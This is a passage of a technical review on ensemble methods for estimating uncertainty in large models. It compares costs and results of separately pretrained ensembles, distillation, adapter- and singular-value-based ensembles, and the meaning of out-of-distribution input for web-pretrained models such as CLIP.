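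Serving an ensemble takes as much compute as serving all its members separately. Running the five members in parallel keeps the waiting time close to that of one member, but takes five times the hardware. Per token served, the five models need 2.24 times as many operations as the 157-billion model. After about 7.6 trillion tokens, the difference reaches 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as it took to train the whole ensemble. A developer can reduce the serving compute, though not the training compute, by letting one member answer every request and running the other four only on a sample, or only on requests where a mistake would be serious.

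### One larger network in place of an ensemble

On image classifiers, a single larger network seems to provide most of the benefits of an ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accepted that an ensemble beats its members in accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. They asked whether disagreement between the members is the reason, and whether a single network could do as well. They trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and added 137 CIFAR-10 and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies.

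They measure the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ p(y)², which is zero when one class has all the probability. The uncertainty of an ensemble then splits into

U(p̄) = variance between members + mean U of the members.

If one member predicts 0.9/0.1 and the other 0.1/0.9, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their average, 0.5/0.5, has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the 0.32 difference comes from variance between the two predictions.

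Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when they compared images with the same mean member uncertainty, the variance between members' predictions was nearly identical on both kinds. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on shifted images because each was less sure, so their disagreement added little to what a user could have learned without an ensemble.

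For the Brier score, the variance among members' predictions is exactly the amount by which the ensemble beats its average member, just as the spread is for the log loss. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had almost the same Brier score as a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, and both improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. So disagreement among the ensemble's members did point to errors that a better model could remove, but the wider network removed them without using that disagreement.

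For single networks, performance on the ordinary test set predicts performance on shifted images quite closely. Ensembles showed the same relationship for accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration error. A single network that matches an ensemble on ordinary images should therefore also match it on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues report similar results for ensembles that mix architectures and for Monte Carlo dropout.

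Their shifted test sets were newly collected images, images from another source and artificially corrupted images, all from the original classes, so the results provide little evidence about semantic shift. The findings also may not carry over to text. Nearly every CIFAR-10 image has one correct label, so an unsure network usually lacks knowledge. A language model may also be unsure because many continuations are good. This may be why spread predicted error better than a single model's entropy did in the larger public language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured.

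Even for small networks, an ensemble can outperform a single larger model. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) reports that splitting one wide network into several independent thinner ones improved performance once the memory budget was large enough.

### When text is scarce

The 157-billion-parameter model in the table needs 1.7 trillion more training tokens than the ensemble does. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) study pretraining when no more text is available. They cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. To imitate the resulting shortage, they trained on only 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute.

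With the usual training settings, repeating the text too often or making the model too large raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this by increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to up to about 30 times its usual strength. The loss then fell steadily with model size, and they fitted a power law to estimate the value it would approach as the model kept growing. Next, they trained several models of 300 million parameters from different seeds and averaged their logits, the raw scores before softmax, which amounts to geometric pooling. They fitted a similar curve to the ensemble's loss as the number of members grew.

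| Approach, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One ever larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million members, same settings | 3.34 |
| Ever more 300-million members, settings tuned for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger members | 3.17 |

The tuned members were trained for more epochs with less weight decay, so each one overfits. Kim and colleagues suggest this may help the members learn different aspects of the data. The best settings for a member of a large ensemble therefore differed from the best settings for a single model.

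All the limits in the table are extrapolated, and those for ensembles are based on five members or fewer. Three members with 900 million parameters in total already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size, which is more convincing than the extrapolated ensemble limits. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse estimated limit than the single model, so members can also be too small.

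The setting is far from ordinary pretraining. A 300-million-parameter model trained for 16 passes over 200 million distinct tokens has less than one distinct token per parameter, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule. The advantage persisted in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves predict that it continues beyond that, but 1.6 billion tokens is about a thousandth of the data in the 70-billion-parameter example.

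Specialised data can run short much sooner than general web text. Kim and colleagues trained the pretrained model Llama 3.2 3B further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, though it used an earlier study's training settings, which Kim and colleagues had already improved on.

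### The predicted crossover

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will eventually win even without a shortage of text. An ensemble has a lower loss than a larger model if its spread exceeds the amount by which the larger model improves on the average member. Suppose that the part of the loss that depends on model size is a·N^(−α), and that the spread of a very large ensemble is c·N^(−γ). A pair has half of that spread. One model with 2N parameters and the same training data improves on a model with N parameters by a(1 − 2^(−α))·N^(−α). The pair therefore wins if

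(c/2)·N^(−γ) > a(1 − 2^(−α))·N^(−α).

Both sides shrink as N grows. The right side shrinks faster if α is larger than γ, as it was in every family they fitted, so the pair wins once N exceeds

N\* = [2a(1 − 2^(−α)) / c]^(1/(α − γ)).

In this comparison, the pair and the larger model use the same amount of compute to train and to serve. The other comparison matches only training compute, and gives the larger model √2 times the parameters and data of each model in the pair. The crossover then comes later, because the larger model also gains from the extra data. Even past the crossover, the pair takes √2 times as much compute to serve.

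The predicted sizes are very uncertain. For Pythia with fixed data, a pair would overtake the larger model at between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. Even the lower figure is about 7,000 times the size of the largest Pythia models in the fit. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, with matched training compute, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. The two families follow different training schedules, so comparing their ranges does not test whether the crossover comes later under matched compute. Both ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the irreducible loss. The exponent 1/(α − γ) magnifies every other error as well. If α and γ differ by 0.1, a 10% error inside the brackets moves the crossover by a factor of 2.6. For the same DataDecide models, a triple would overtake a pair at between 1.3 trillion and 620 trillion parameters per member.

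Most of the ensembles Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured on web text had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. In one direct test, they pooled two DataDecide models of 371 million parameters each.

| Model | Training tokens | Loss, nats per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of 371-million models | 29.5 billion for each | 0.5594 |
| One 759-million model | 29.5 billion | 0.5650 |
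| One 598-million model | 36.7 billion | 0.5594 |

The pair beat the model that had about as many parameters as the two combined and was trained on the same data. It tied with the model trained with the same compute but a better balance of size and data. The comparison used available checkpoints, and neither larger model had finished its planned training schedule, so each might have done better with a schedule designed for its budget.

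Ensembles did better on specialised text such as folk tunes and formal proofs, where the spread is larger, and many beat a single model with the same budget. This fits poorly with Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembles have no special robustness, although the test and the kind of model were different.

### What a distilled student keeps

A developer can avoid most of the serving cost through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate another model or an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed that text with the original 200 million training tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the serving cost.

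Part of that gain did not require an ensemble. A student trained on text from a single 300-million-parameter model of the same size reached about 3.43, which was more than half of the improvement. The developer must still train all eight members before distilling them.

A lower loss does not by itself mean that the student warns users of errors better, and this student does not preserve the disagreement between ensemble members. It was trained on tokens sampled from the ensemble's average prediction, which is the same whether two members predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 or both predict 0.5/0.5. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) notes more generally that a student trained on the average prediction can report total uncertainty but cannot split it into its sources.

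*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) proposed training the student to predict how the members' predictions are distributed. The student outputs one positive parameter per class, and together these parameters define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. The ratios between the parameters set the average prediction, and their sum controls how tightly the vectors cluster around it. With two classes, a Dirichlet distribution with both parameters at 0.28 has the same mean and variance as the disagreeing pair above. For the pair that agrees on 0.5/0.5, both parameters would be very large. One pass through the student gives both the average prediction and an estimate of the disagreement.

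In *Hydra*, Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020) train a student with one shared body and a separate output head for each ensemble member, so it needs only slightly more parameters than an ordinary student. They report that it captured the ensemble's uncertainty both on data like the training set and on out-of-distribution tests. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) extends the Dirichlet idea to models that predict numbers.

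This method is harder to apply to a language model, which chooses among about 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary and about 150,000 in the one shared by the Qwen generations. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) adapts the training objective to tasks with many classes. Even if that worked perfectly, two difficulties would remain. The method is of little use if the members are overconfident and hardly differ, as *Self-Distribution Distillation* notes. The student also learns to predict disagreement from the inputs used in distillation, so on very different inputs its estimate may be as unreliable as any other output of a single network.

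### Storing copies and paying for them

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue for sampling a network's weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo. One criticism of this approach is that nobody will ever be able to store several copies of a model like GPT-5. They reply that any organisation able to train such a model will also have the resources to store copies of it.

Ten copies of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, fit in 20 terabytes of disk, but producing them is much harder than storing them. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training that precedes it. If this held for the 70-billion-parameter model, each chain would add roughly another 5.9 × 10²³ operations. They also recommend running several chains in parallel from independently trained networks, each of which would require its own pretraining run.

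Serving is even more expensive. Sommer and Rügamer call it the key practical bottleneck and estimate that a sampled network can cost up to 1,000 times as much to run as an ordinary one. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller, more informative set.

Their case is mainly about smaller models. The largest example in their summary of the evidence is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in which the experimenters sampled only 218 million of the parameters. Sampling raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but it also raised the loss on English text slightly, from 4.20 to 4.40. A developer choosing between the two versions by loss alone would have picked the one that was worse at detection.

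Some developers publish repeated pretraining runs at moderate scale. The Marin project released its Delphi models with three seeds at each of eleven sizes, up to 9.7 billion parameters. No Delphi run used more than about 160 billion tokens, so the three runs at the largest size together took at most 2.8 × 10²² operations, less than 5% of one run of the 70-billion-parameter example. OLMo-7B has a separately trained twin, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two after 2 trillion tokens each, or about 8.3 × 10²² operations per model. They call for larger ensembles of independent seeds, which would also show whether the crossover exists.

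Successive generations of a model are cheaper ensemble members because the developer has already paid to train them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested Qwen pairs of this kind. Such a pair still costs twice as much to serve as one model, and pooling is only guaranteed to beat the two models' average performance. If the newer model is much better than the older one, the pair may do worse than the newer model alone.

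## Ensembles that share one pretrained model

A developer who cannot afford to repeat pretraining can still build an ensemble by making several slightly different versions of one pretrained model. The members share nearly all their weights, so storing sixteen takes little more space than storing one. Most of these methods create the differences during fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of a particular task.

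### Members made from adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trained correction, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B might be 4,096 × 8 and A might be 8 × 4,096, where 8 is the rank of the adapter. B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters on the same task, each from its own random start, and averages the predictions of the resulting models.

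Other methods train one adapter and draw the members from a probability distribution centred on it. The Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian distribution with the covariance matrix

(H + λI)⁻¹

where H is the curvature of the training loss around the trained adapter, summed over the training examples, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ expresses how narrow the distribution of the weights was assumed to be before training. In directions where the loss rises steeply, other weights would fit the data much worse, so the Gaussian is narrow. In flat directions, the data hardly constrain the weights, and λ determines the width.

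BLoB, short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, treats each entry of A as a separate Gaussian variable and learns its mean and width during fine-tuning. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to avoid this extra training. Their method turns any finished adapter into a distribution:

1. Rewrite B as U diag(d) Vᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and d lists the strength of each. Move Vᵀ over to A, which leaves the product BA unchanged.
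2. Add random noise to the new A, with standard deviation σ/dᵢ in row i. Dividing by dᵢ makes the noise in the full weight matrix equally strong in every direction that the adapter can change.
3. Search for the largest σ that changes the loss on a set of familiar examples by no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.3%. The experiments used 500 training examples and at most five rounds of search.
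4. For each new question, draw ten noisy adapters and average their predictions.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search has the same solution as generalised variational inference, a Bayesian method that balances the loss against the distance from a prior distribution. Every such balance has a matching tolerance that gives the same σ, but the user still has to choose the tolerance, and that choice partly determines how much the members disagree.

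### Members made by rescaling

BatchEnsemble (2020) gives each member two vectors, r and s, and multiplies the shared weight in row i and column j by rᵢsⱼ. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each member needs only 8,192 numbers of its own. *Plex* (2022), an early project to make large pretrained models more reliable, used this technique.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, reduce the number further. Their method, Singular Value Ensembles or SVE, starts from the fact that any weight matrix can be written as

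W = U S Vᵀ

where S has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The layer measures how far its input points along each direction in V, multiplies the result by the matching singular value, and sends it out along the matching direction in U. All members share U and V, and member m has its own singular values:

Wₘ = U Sₘ Vᵀ.

At the start of training, the method multiplies each member's singular values by random factors that differ from 1 by about 1%. It then trains all the members together on their average loss. Each member also has its own bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output, and its own final layer for choosing a class.

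Members can change how strongly the model uses an existing direction but cannot create a new one. Suppose the matrix W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One member might change these values to 3.1 and 0.9, and another to 2.8 and 1.2, but neither could make the first input affect the second output.

In a transformer of width d, each layer has about 12d² weights and 6d singular values. Without bias terms, an ensemble of M members therefore adds the fraction

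6d(M − 1) / 12d² = (M − 1) / (2d)

to the size of the model. For LLaMA-2-7B, with d = 4,096, sixteen members add 15/8,192, or about 0.2%. The final layers add a little more.

Sharing a pretrained model saves storage but not computation, because every member still needs its own pass through the network. With eight members based on BERT, a small language model, Turkoglu and colleagues measured 175.2 billion operations per input for both SVE and a LoRA ensemble, eight times as many as for one model. SVE added 1.0% to the parameters and the LoRA ensemble added 10.3%. Their program ran the members in parallel on one processor, so it did not achieve the full memory saving while running.

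### Results on fine-tuned tasks

Turkoglu and colleagues compared SVE with what they call a deep ensemble, whose members are fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in percentage points. The image ensembles have four members, and the ensembles for SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, have eight.

| Task | One fine-tuned model | One model, only singular values trained | Fine-tuned ensemble | LoRA ensemble | SVE |
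|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 86.3 / 3.9 | 91.8 / 1.8 | 91.5 / 0.9 | 94.6 / 1.1 | 95.4 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1 / 6.2 | 82.6 / 1.1 | 85.4 / 3.9 | 88.2 / 1.1 | 85.6 / 2.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 60.2 / 11.6 | 78.4 / 8.2 | 65.4 / 7.6 | 78.4 / 6.6 | 79.5 / 6.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 81.4 / 8.6 | 87.2 / 1.9 | 89.2 / 13.3 | 86.1 / 9.0 | 90.1 / 2.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 / 6.4 | 91.5 / 4.0 | 93.2 / 4.7 | 92.7 / 3.8 | 92.0 / 2.8 |

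SVE was better calibrated than the fine-tuned ensemble on four of the five tasks and nearly equal on Flowers102. Some of its advantage comes from how it fine-tunes the model rather than from ensembling. On DTD, one model with only its singular values trained was 13 points more accurate than the fine-tuned ensemble. On CIFAR-100 and Oxford Pets, that single model also had a lower ECE than SVE. The Oxford Pets test allowed only about 200 training steps, which suits methods that train few parameters. BatchEnsemble did badly there, with an ECE of 48.7.

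On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, SVE with sixteen members had an ECE of 3.8, compared with 9.9 for a deep ensemble with three members. Both had an accuracy of 85.8%. The deep ensemble's figures came from an earlier study. The number of members doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since SVE had an ECE of 8.5 with two members and 5.8 with four.

Turkoglu and colleagues tested how well models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 could distinguish CIFAR-100 images from out-of-distribution images, which they took from CIFAR-10. They scored each image by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. The AUROC was 0.766 for a single model, 0.792 for the fine-tuned ensemble, 0.816 for SVE and 0.828 for the LoRA ensemble.

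They also measured disagreement as mutual information, in a single run.

| Ensemble | Disagreement on CIFAR-100 | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | AUROC of disagreement | AUROC of total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.110 | 0.354 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| SVE | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.827 | 0.839 |

SVE members disagreed roughly one-fifteenth as much as the separately fine-tuned members, but their disagreement ranked the images equally well. As with Kirsch's wide networks, lower disagreement did not make detection worse. For SVE, the entropy of the averaged prediction detected unfamiliar images better than disagreement did.

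Larger random changes at initialization can make SVE members disagree more, but this does not necessarily improve the ensemble. On Flowers102, increasing the size of these changes from 1% to 10% raised mutual information from 0.039 to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 76.3%.

The quality of the pretrained model also matters. In another test on CIFAR-100, SVE did worst of all the methods when the network started from random weights and best when it started from DINOv2, the most extensively pretrained network in the comparison. This is expected because SVE can only reweight the directions already in the network's weights.

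### Errors that every member inherits

The dependence on one pretrained model limits what agreement between these members can show. The argument has three premises:

1. All the members contain the same pretrained weights, with small changes.
2. If those weights produce an error that the changes leave in place, every member makes the same error.
3. Disagreement measures only the differences between members.

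Agreement between the members therefore does not show that the pretrained weights are free of error. Suppose a model has learned a false claim about a drug from many web pages, and a developer fine-tunes sixteen adapters on medical questions that never mention the drug. All sixteen may repeat the claim with high confidence. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that SVE can inherit biases and spurious correlations from the pretrained model.

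The argument does not establish how much disagreement an ensemble loses in practice. Separately pretrained models also share errors, especially when they learn from the same corpus. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the further loss from shared training using late branching, in which models share only the early part of their training.

They used their byte-level models, with up to 170 million parameters, and trained each for 200 bytes of text per parameter. At four points along the way, they copied the model and continued training the copy on the same remaining text in a different order. All the weights could still change. They then compared the spread (the amount by which pooling lowers the members' average loss) with that of two models trained separately from the start. With f for the shared fraction of training, the result was approximately

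share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × f^0.445.

For a pair of models, sharing a fraction f saves f/2 of the training cost. The table applies both formulas.

| Shared fraction of training | Spread lost | Training cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 17% | 1% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 6% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 31% |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 82% | 45% |

Late branching therefore removes too much disagreement between the copies to justify the compute it saves. Sharing half the training saves only a quarter of the compute but removes nearly two thirds of the spread. When the copies branched off after 62.5% of training, their final weights had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with the original model's.

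Adapters reduced the spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the models at the 62.5% point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining text. These pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of the fully trained branches, and 9% to 18% of the spread of separately trained models. Even when the adapter rank was raised to half the model's width, the pairs had less than half the spread of the fully trained branches.

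The adapter pairs disagreed less but made larger errors. Even the pooled prediction of two adapters had a loss 0.010 to 0.044 bits per byte higher than that of a single model whose weights had all continued training.

In the largest Delphi models, about 14% of the average error showed up as disagreement between separately trained seeds. If adapters kept 9% to 18% of that disagreement and the members' average error stayed the same, only about 1% to 3% of the error would show up this way. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from very small models to much larger ones.

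The experiment has other limits. It had only one original model at each size. The formula must also fail when the models share all their training, because it would still leave 14% of the spread, whereas identical models have none. The adapters used a fresh optimiser and a learning rate tuned only at the smallest size, so their low rank may not be the sole reason for the drop. The adapters also continued pretraining on general text instead of learning a new task.

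Rosso and colleagues did test fine-tuning on new tasks, in the Phi-2 experiment where their measures of uncertainty stayed flat. They trained LoRA adapters on increasing amounts of data from ARC and from Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapters. They attribute the flat curves to the tiny size of the fine-tuning data compared with the pretraining data, which had already saturated the measures.

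Another possible cause is that the prior dominates the covariance formula. For a single weight, suppose each of n examples contributes 0.001 to the curvature and the prior term λ is 100. The variance is then 1/(0.001n + 100), so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples lowers it only from 1/101 to 1/110. In experiments on small networks, Rosso and colleagues saw a transition from uncertainty determined by the prior to uncertainty determined by the data, but they do not report whether the prior dominated for Phi-2. Whatever the cause, the measures did not show how much the model had learned from the additional labels.

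### Uncertainty about the new labels

One argument for shared-weight ensembles is that developers often need to know only how uncertain a model is about their own task. Someone who adapts a model to identify pet breeds, for example, wants to know how certain it is about the breed, given a few thousand labelled photographs. Members with different adapters and final layers represent different ways of fitting those photographs. Developers can also use labelled test images to expose any error inherited from the pretrained model that affects the task, and to measure calibration directly.

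The good classification results support this reply. The studies used different baselines, so these results do not contradict the loss of spread in late branching.

| Study | Task | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Turkoglu and colleagues | Classifying images and text after fine-tuning | Ensembles fine-tuned from the same pretrained model |
| Shi and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning | Single adapters, an ensemble of adapters and other adapter methods, all on one Llama model |
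| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Predicting the next byte of general text | Models trained separately from the start |
| Rosso and colleagues | Question pairs and multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning | The same method with less fine-tuning data |

When SVE matches a deep ensemble, the members of that ensemble all start from the same pretrained model. The result shows that a developer can replace separate fine-tuning runs with a method that needs far fewer resources, but it provides no evidence about how SVE would compare with separately pretrained models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same point about an earlier study by Mühlematter and colleagues, which found favourable diversity and calibration in LoRA ensembles.

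The reply also depends on the questions asked in deployment resembling the fine-tuning examples. To test this, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They then evaluated the models on ARC-Challenge, which has harder school science questions, and on college chemistry. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | College chemistry |
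|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 9.8 | 14.5 | 32.5 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8.2 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.9 | 7.8 | 14.5 |
| BLoB | 2.9 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| Training-free method on the ordinary adapter | 7.2 | 6.5 | 14.6 |

Every method improved on the ordinary adapter, and the gains were largest in chemistry. But the best ECE in chemistry was still 14.5, and BLoB's rose from 2.9 on OpenBookQA, the fine-tuning task, to 16.7. Good calibration on the fine-tuning task may therefore not extend to other kinds of questions, and a developer who had checked only OpenBookQA would have been far too optimistic about chemistry. The experiment doesn't show that inherited errors caused the poor calibration in chemistry, because those questions were also much harder, and the best method answered only half of them correctly.

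### Pairing a large model with a small one

Ensemble members can come from different pretrained models if the developer can find a second model that takes little compute to run. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) pairs a large image classifier with a much smaller, separately pretrained one, and fine-tunes each separately. Many small models are free to download, so the developer need not pay to pretrain one. One possible pair combines a network with 89 million parameters and 84.1% accuracy on ImageNet with one that has 9 million parameters and 79.7% accuracy.

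The duo adds the raw scores of the two models with different weights:

scores of the duo = a × scores of the large model + b × scores of the small model.

The weights a and b minimize the loss on a held-out validation set. If the small model doesn't help, b can go to zero, leaving only the large model. The weighting was necessary because, with equal weights, adding a very small model often made the predictions worse.

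Zhou and colleagues paired four large models with many smaller ones and tested these duos on ImageNet, on wildlife images from camera traps, on shifted versions of both, and on a general collection of object photographs. Accuracy improved consistently once the small model added about 10% to the computation, and uncertainty estimates improved with even smaller partners. In almost all cases, the duo's uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones with a higher AUROC than the large model's. This remained true when the duo supplied only the uncertainty and the large model chose the class, so the benefit did not come only from better answers. The duos could also answer a larger share of the images while keeping 98% of those answers correct.

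Calibration hardly changed because the large models were already temperature-scaled. Adding the small model mainly improved the duo's ranking of its answers from most to least certain.

The two models in a duo share no pretrained weights, so the argument about inherited weights does not apply directly to them. They may still have learned the same errors from similar data. The baseline was the large model alone, so the study does not show that a duo beats a single model with the same total compute. Abe and colleagues consider that comparison decisive for full ensembles. All the tests were on image classification, so it remains open whether a small language model could improve a large one's uncertainty estimates in the same way.

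## What counts as out of distribution after web-scale pretraining

Turkoglu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution input for models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The pretrained network inside those models had very probably learned from many photographs of the same kinds of things, such as cats and lorries, so the images were unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data. Whether an input is out of distribution for a foundation model therefore depends on which of several possible reference distributions it is compared with.

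### Choosing the reference distribution

| Reference distribution | What it helps to judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Whether the model had much chance to learn about this kind of input | The data are often undisclosed and always too large to describe simply |
| Fine-tuning data | Whether the developer's own labels cover this kind of input | It ignores everything the model learned earlier |
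| A benchmark's training split | Whether a detection method can separate two chosen sets of classes | The model may know both sets equally well |
| Expected use | Whether the people deploying the model planned for this kind of input | Nobody has a full sample of future use |

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) divides ImageNet's thousand classes into two halves so that closely related classes fall on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian counts as in distribution and the Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, as out of distribution. The paper tests only methods built on CLIP, a model that learned from web data to match images with captions, and that data almost certainly included both breeds. The split is useful to someone whose product should accept only certain labels, but it does not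 show what lies outside CLIP's training distribution.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, object to defining out-of-distribution input by class at all for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models have no fixed list of classes, and most developers do not release the training data, so nobody can verify that a class was absent. Lin and colleagues instead count an object as out of distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture, or if it appears in an unusual form. They express the link between an image x and a description c as pointwise mutual information:

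PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ]

Suppose captions mention a dog for 1% of all images but for 50% of images like this one. The value is then ln 50 ≈ 3.9. If the dog is instead a small figure on a wide beach, and captions mention it for only 2% of such images, the value is ln 2 ≈ 0.7.

The true probabilities are unknown, so Lin and colleagues estimate the link with several models that score how well an image matches a text. They class an object as hard if all of these models flag it and as simple if only some do. After human checks and random sampling, the benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard. The ten vision-language models tested did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, even though the categories were common.

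Part of that drop may come from selection, because Lin and colleagues chose objects that similar models had already matched poorly. The small dog is also a special kind of unfamiliar input, in that beach photographs with dogs are common on the web and only captions that mention the dog are rare.

### Five meanings of the term

Even with a named reference distribution P over inputs x and correct answers y, people use "out of distribution" for several different situations.

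1. Outside the support: P gives the input a probability of zero.
2. Rare: P gives the input a small but positive probability.
3. New combination: the parts of the input are common under P, but they have seldom or never occurred together.
4. Later in time: the input comes from the world after data collection ended.
5. Changed answer: the input is as probable as before, but P(y | x) is different.

No finite dataset is enough to distinguish the first two. If a kind of image does not occur in 200 million independent draws, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 1.5 in 100 million. Larger datasets also include rarer kinds of input. A kind of image with a probability of one in ten million will probably be missing from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, but a sample of 200 million would contain about twenty examples.

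A sketch of a dog is at most somewhat rare relative to the pretraining data of a web-trained image model, because the web contains many drawings. If a developer has fine-tuned the model only on photographs, the same sketch may lie outside the support of the fine-tuning data. It could also be a new combination of subject and style, if the model was trained on sketches of other animals and photographs of dogs but not on sketches of dogs.

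News of an event after the data cutoff may differ from the training data only in its date. A report that a minister has resigned uses common words in a common order, so a model may assign the text a high probability and can probably summarise it as well as it would an older report. But the model will fail if a user asks about the resignation without supplying the report. A later date does not always lower accuracy. In a test by Noda and colleagues on satellite photographs, five CLIP-based classifiers scored 1.6 to 2.7 points higher on images from different years than on images from the training years.

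A cipher with an unusual shift is a familiar task with a different number if the model has learned the general rule, but a rare task if the model has learned one particular shift from many examples.

A hospital's private record format may never have appeared on the public web, so its layout could lie outside the support of the pretraining data, even though the abbreviations and drug names in the records are familiar. Relative to expected use in that hospital, however, records in this format are the most ordinary input. A system that used the pretraining data as its reference might flag every record, when the staff need to know which records are unusual for their hospital.

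The last case is a familiar question whose answer has changed, such as who leads a country. The wording is identical, so any score the same model computes from the question is the same before and after the change. Ensemble members all trained on the old data would give the old answer. Detecting the change requires information from outside the model, such as a recent document or feedback on its answers.

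### Retraining CLIP without the sketches

Image networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on sketches. CLIP does much better, either because it generalises better from photographs or because it has trained on sketches. Two studies tested which explanation is right by retraining CLIP on filtered web data.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training images that closely resembled test images. They started with LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of a public collection of captioned web images, and added the ImageNet training set.

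1. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet classes, they found the most similar ImageNet training image. They measured similarity by comparing the two images' features in an existing CLIP model.
2. They removed every web image that was more similar to the drawing than that.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. On ImageNet-R, which also includes paintings and other artwork, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. So near-copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

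Many sketches that were less similar to the test images remained in the training data, however. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed images by style instead of by similarity. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural (fine textures preserved), renditions (flat or simplified textures, as in sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. Using classifiers trained on these labels, they estimated that renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the set from which the 2023 study had removed look-alikes of images in six test sets.

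They then selected 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on them alone and, for comparison, on equally large sets that included renditions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training set, 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
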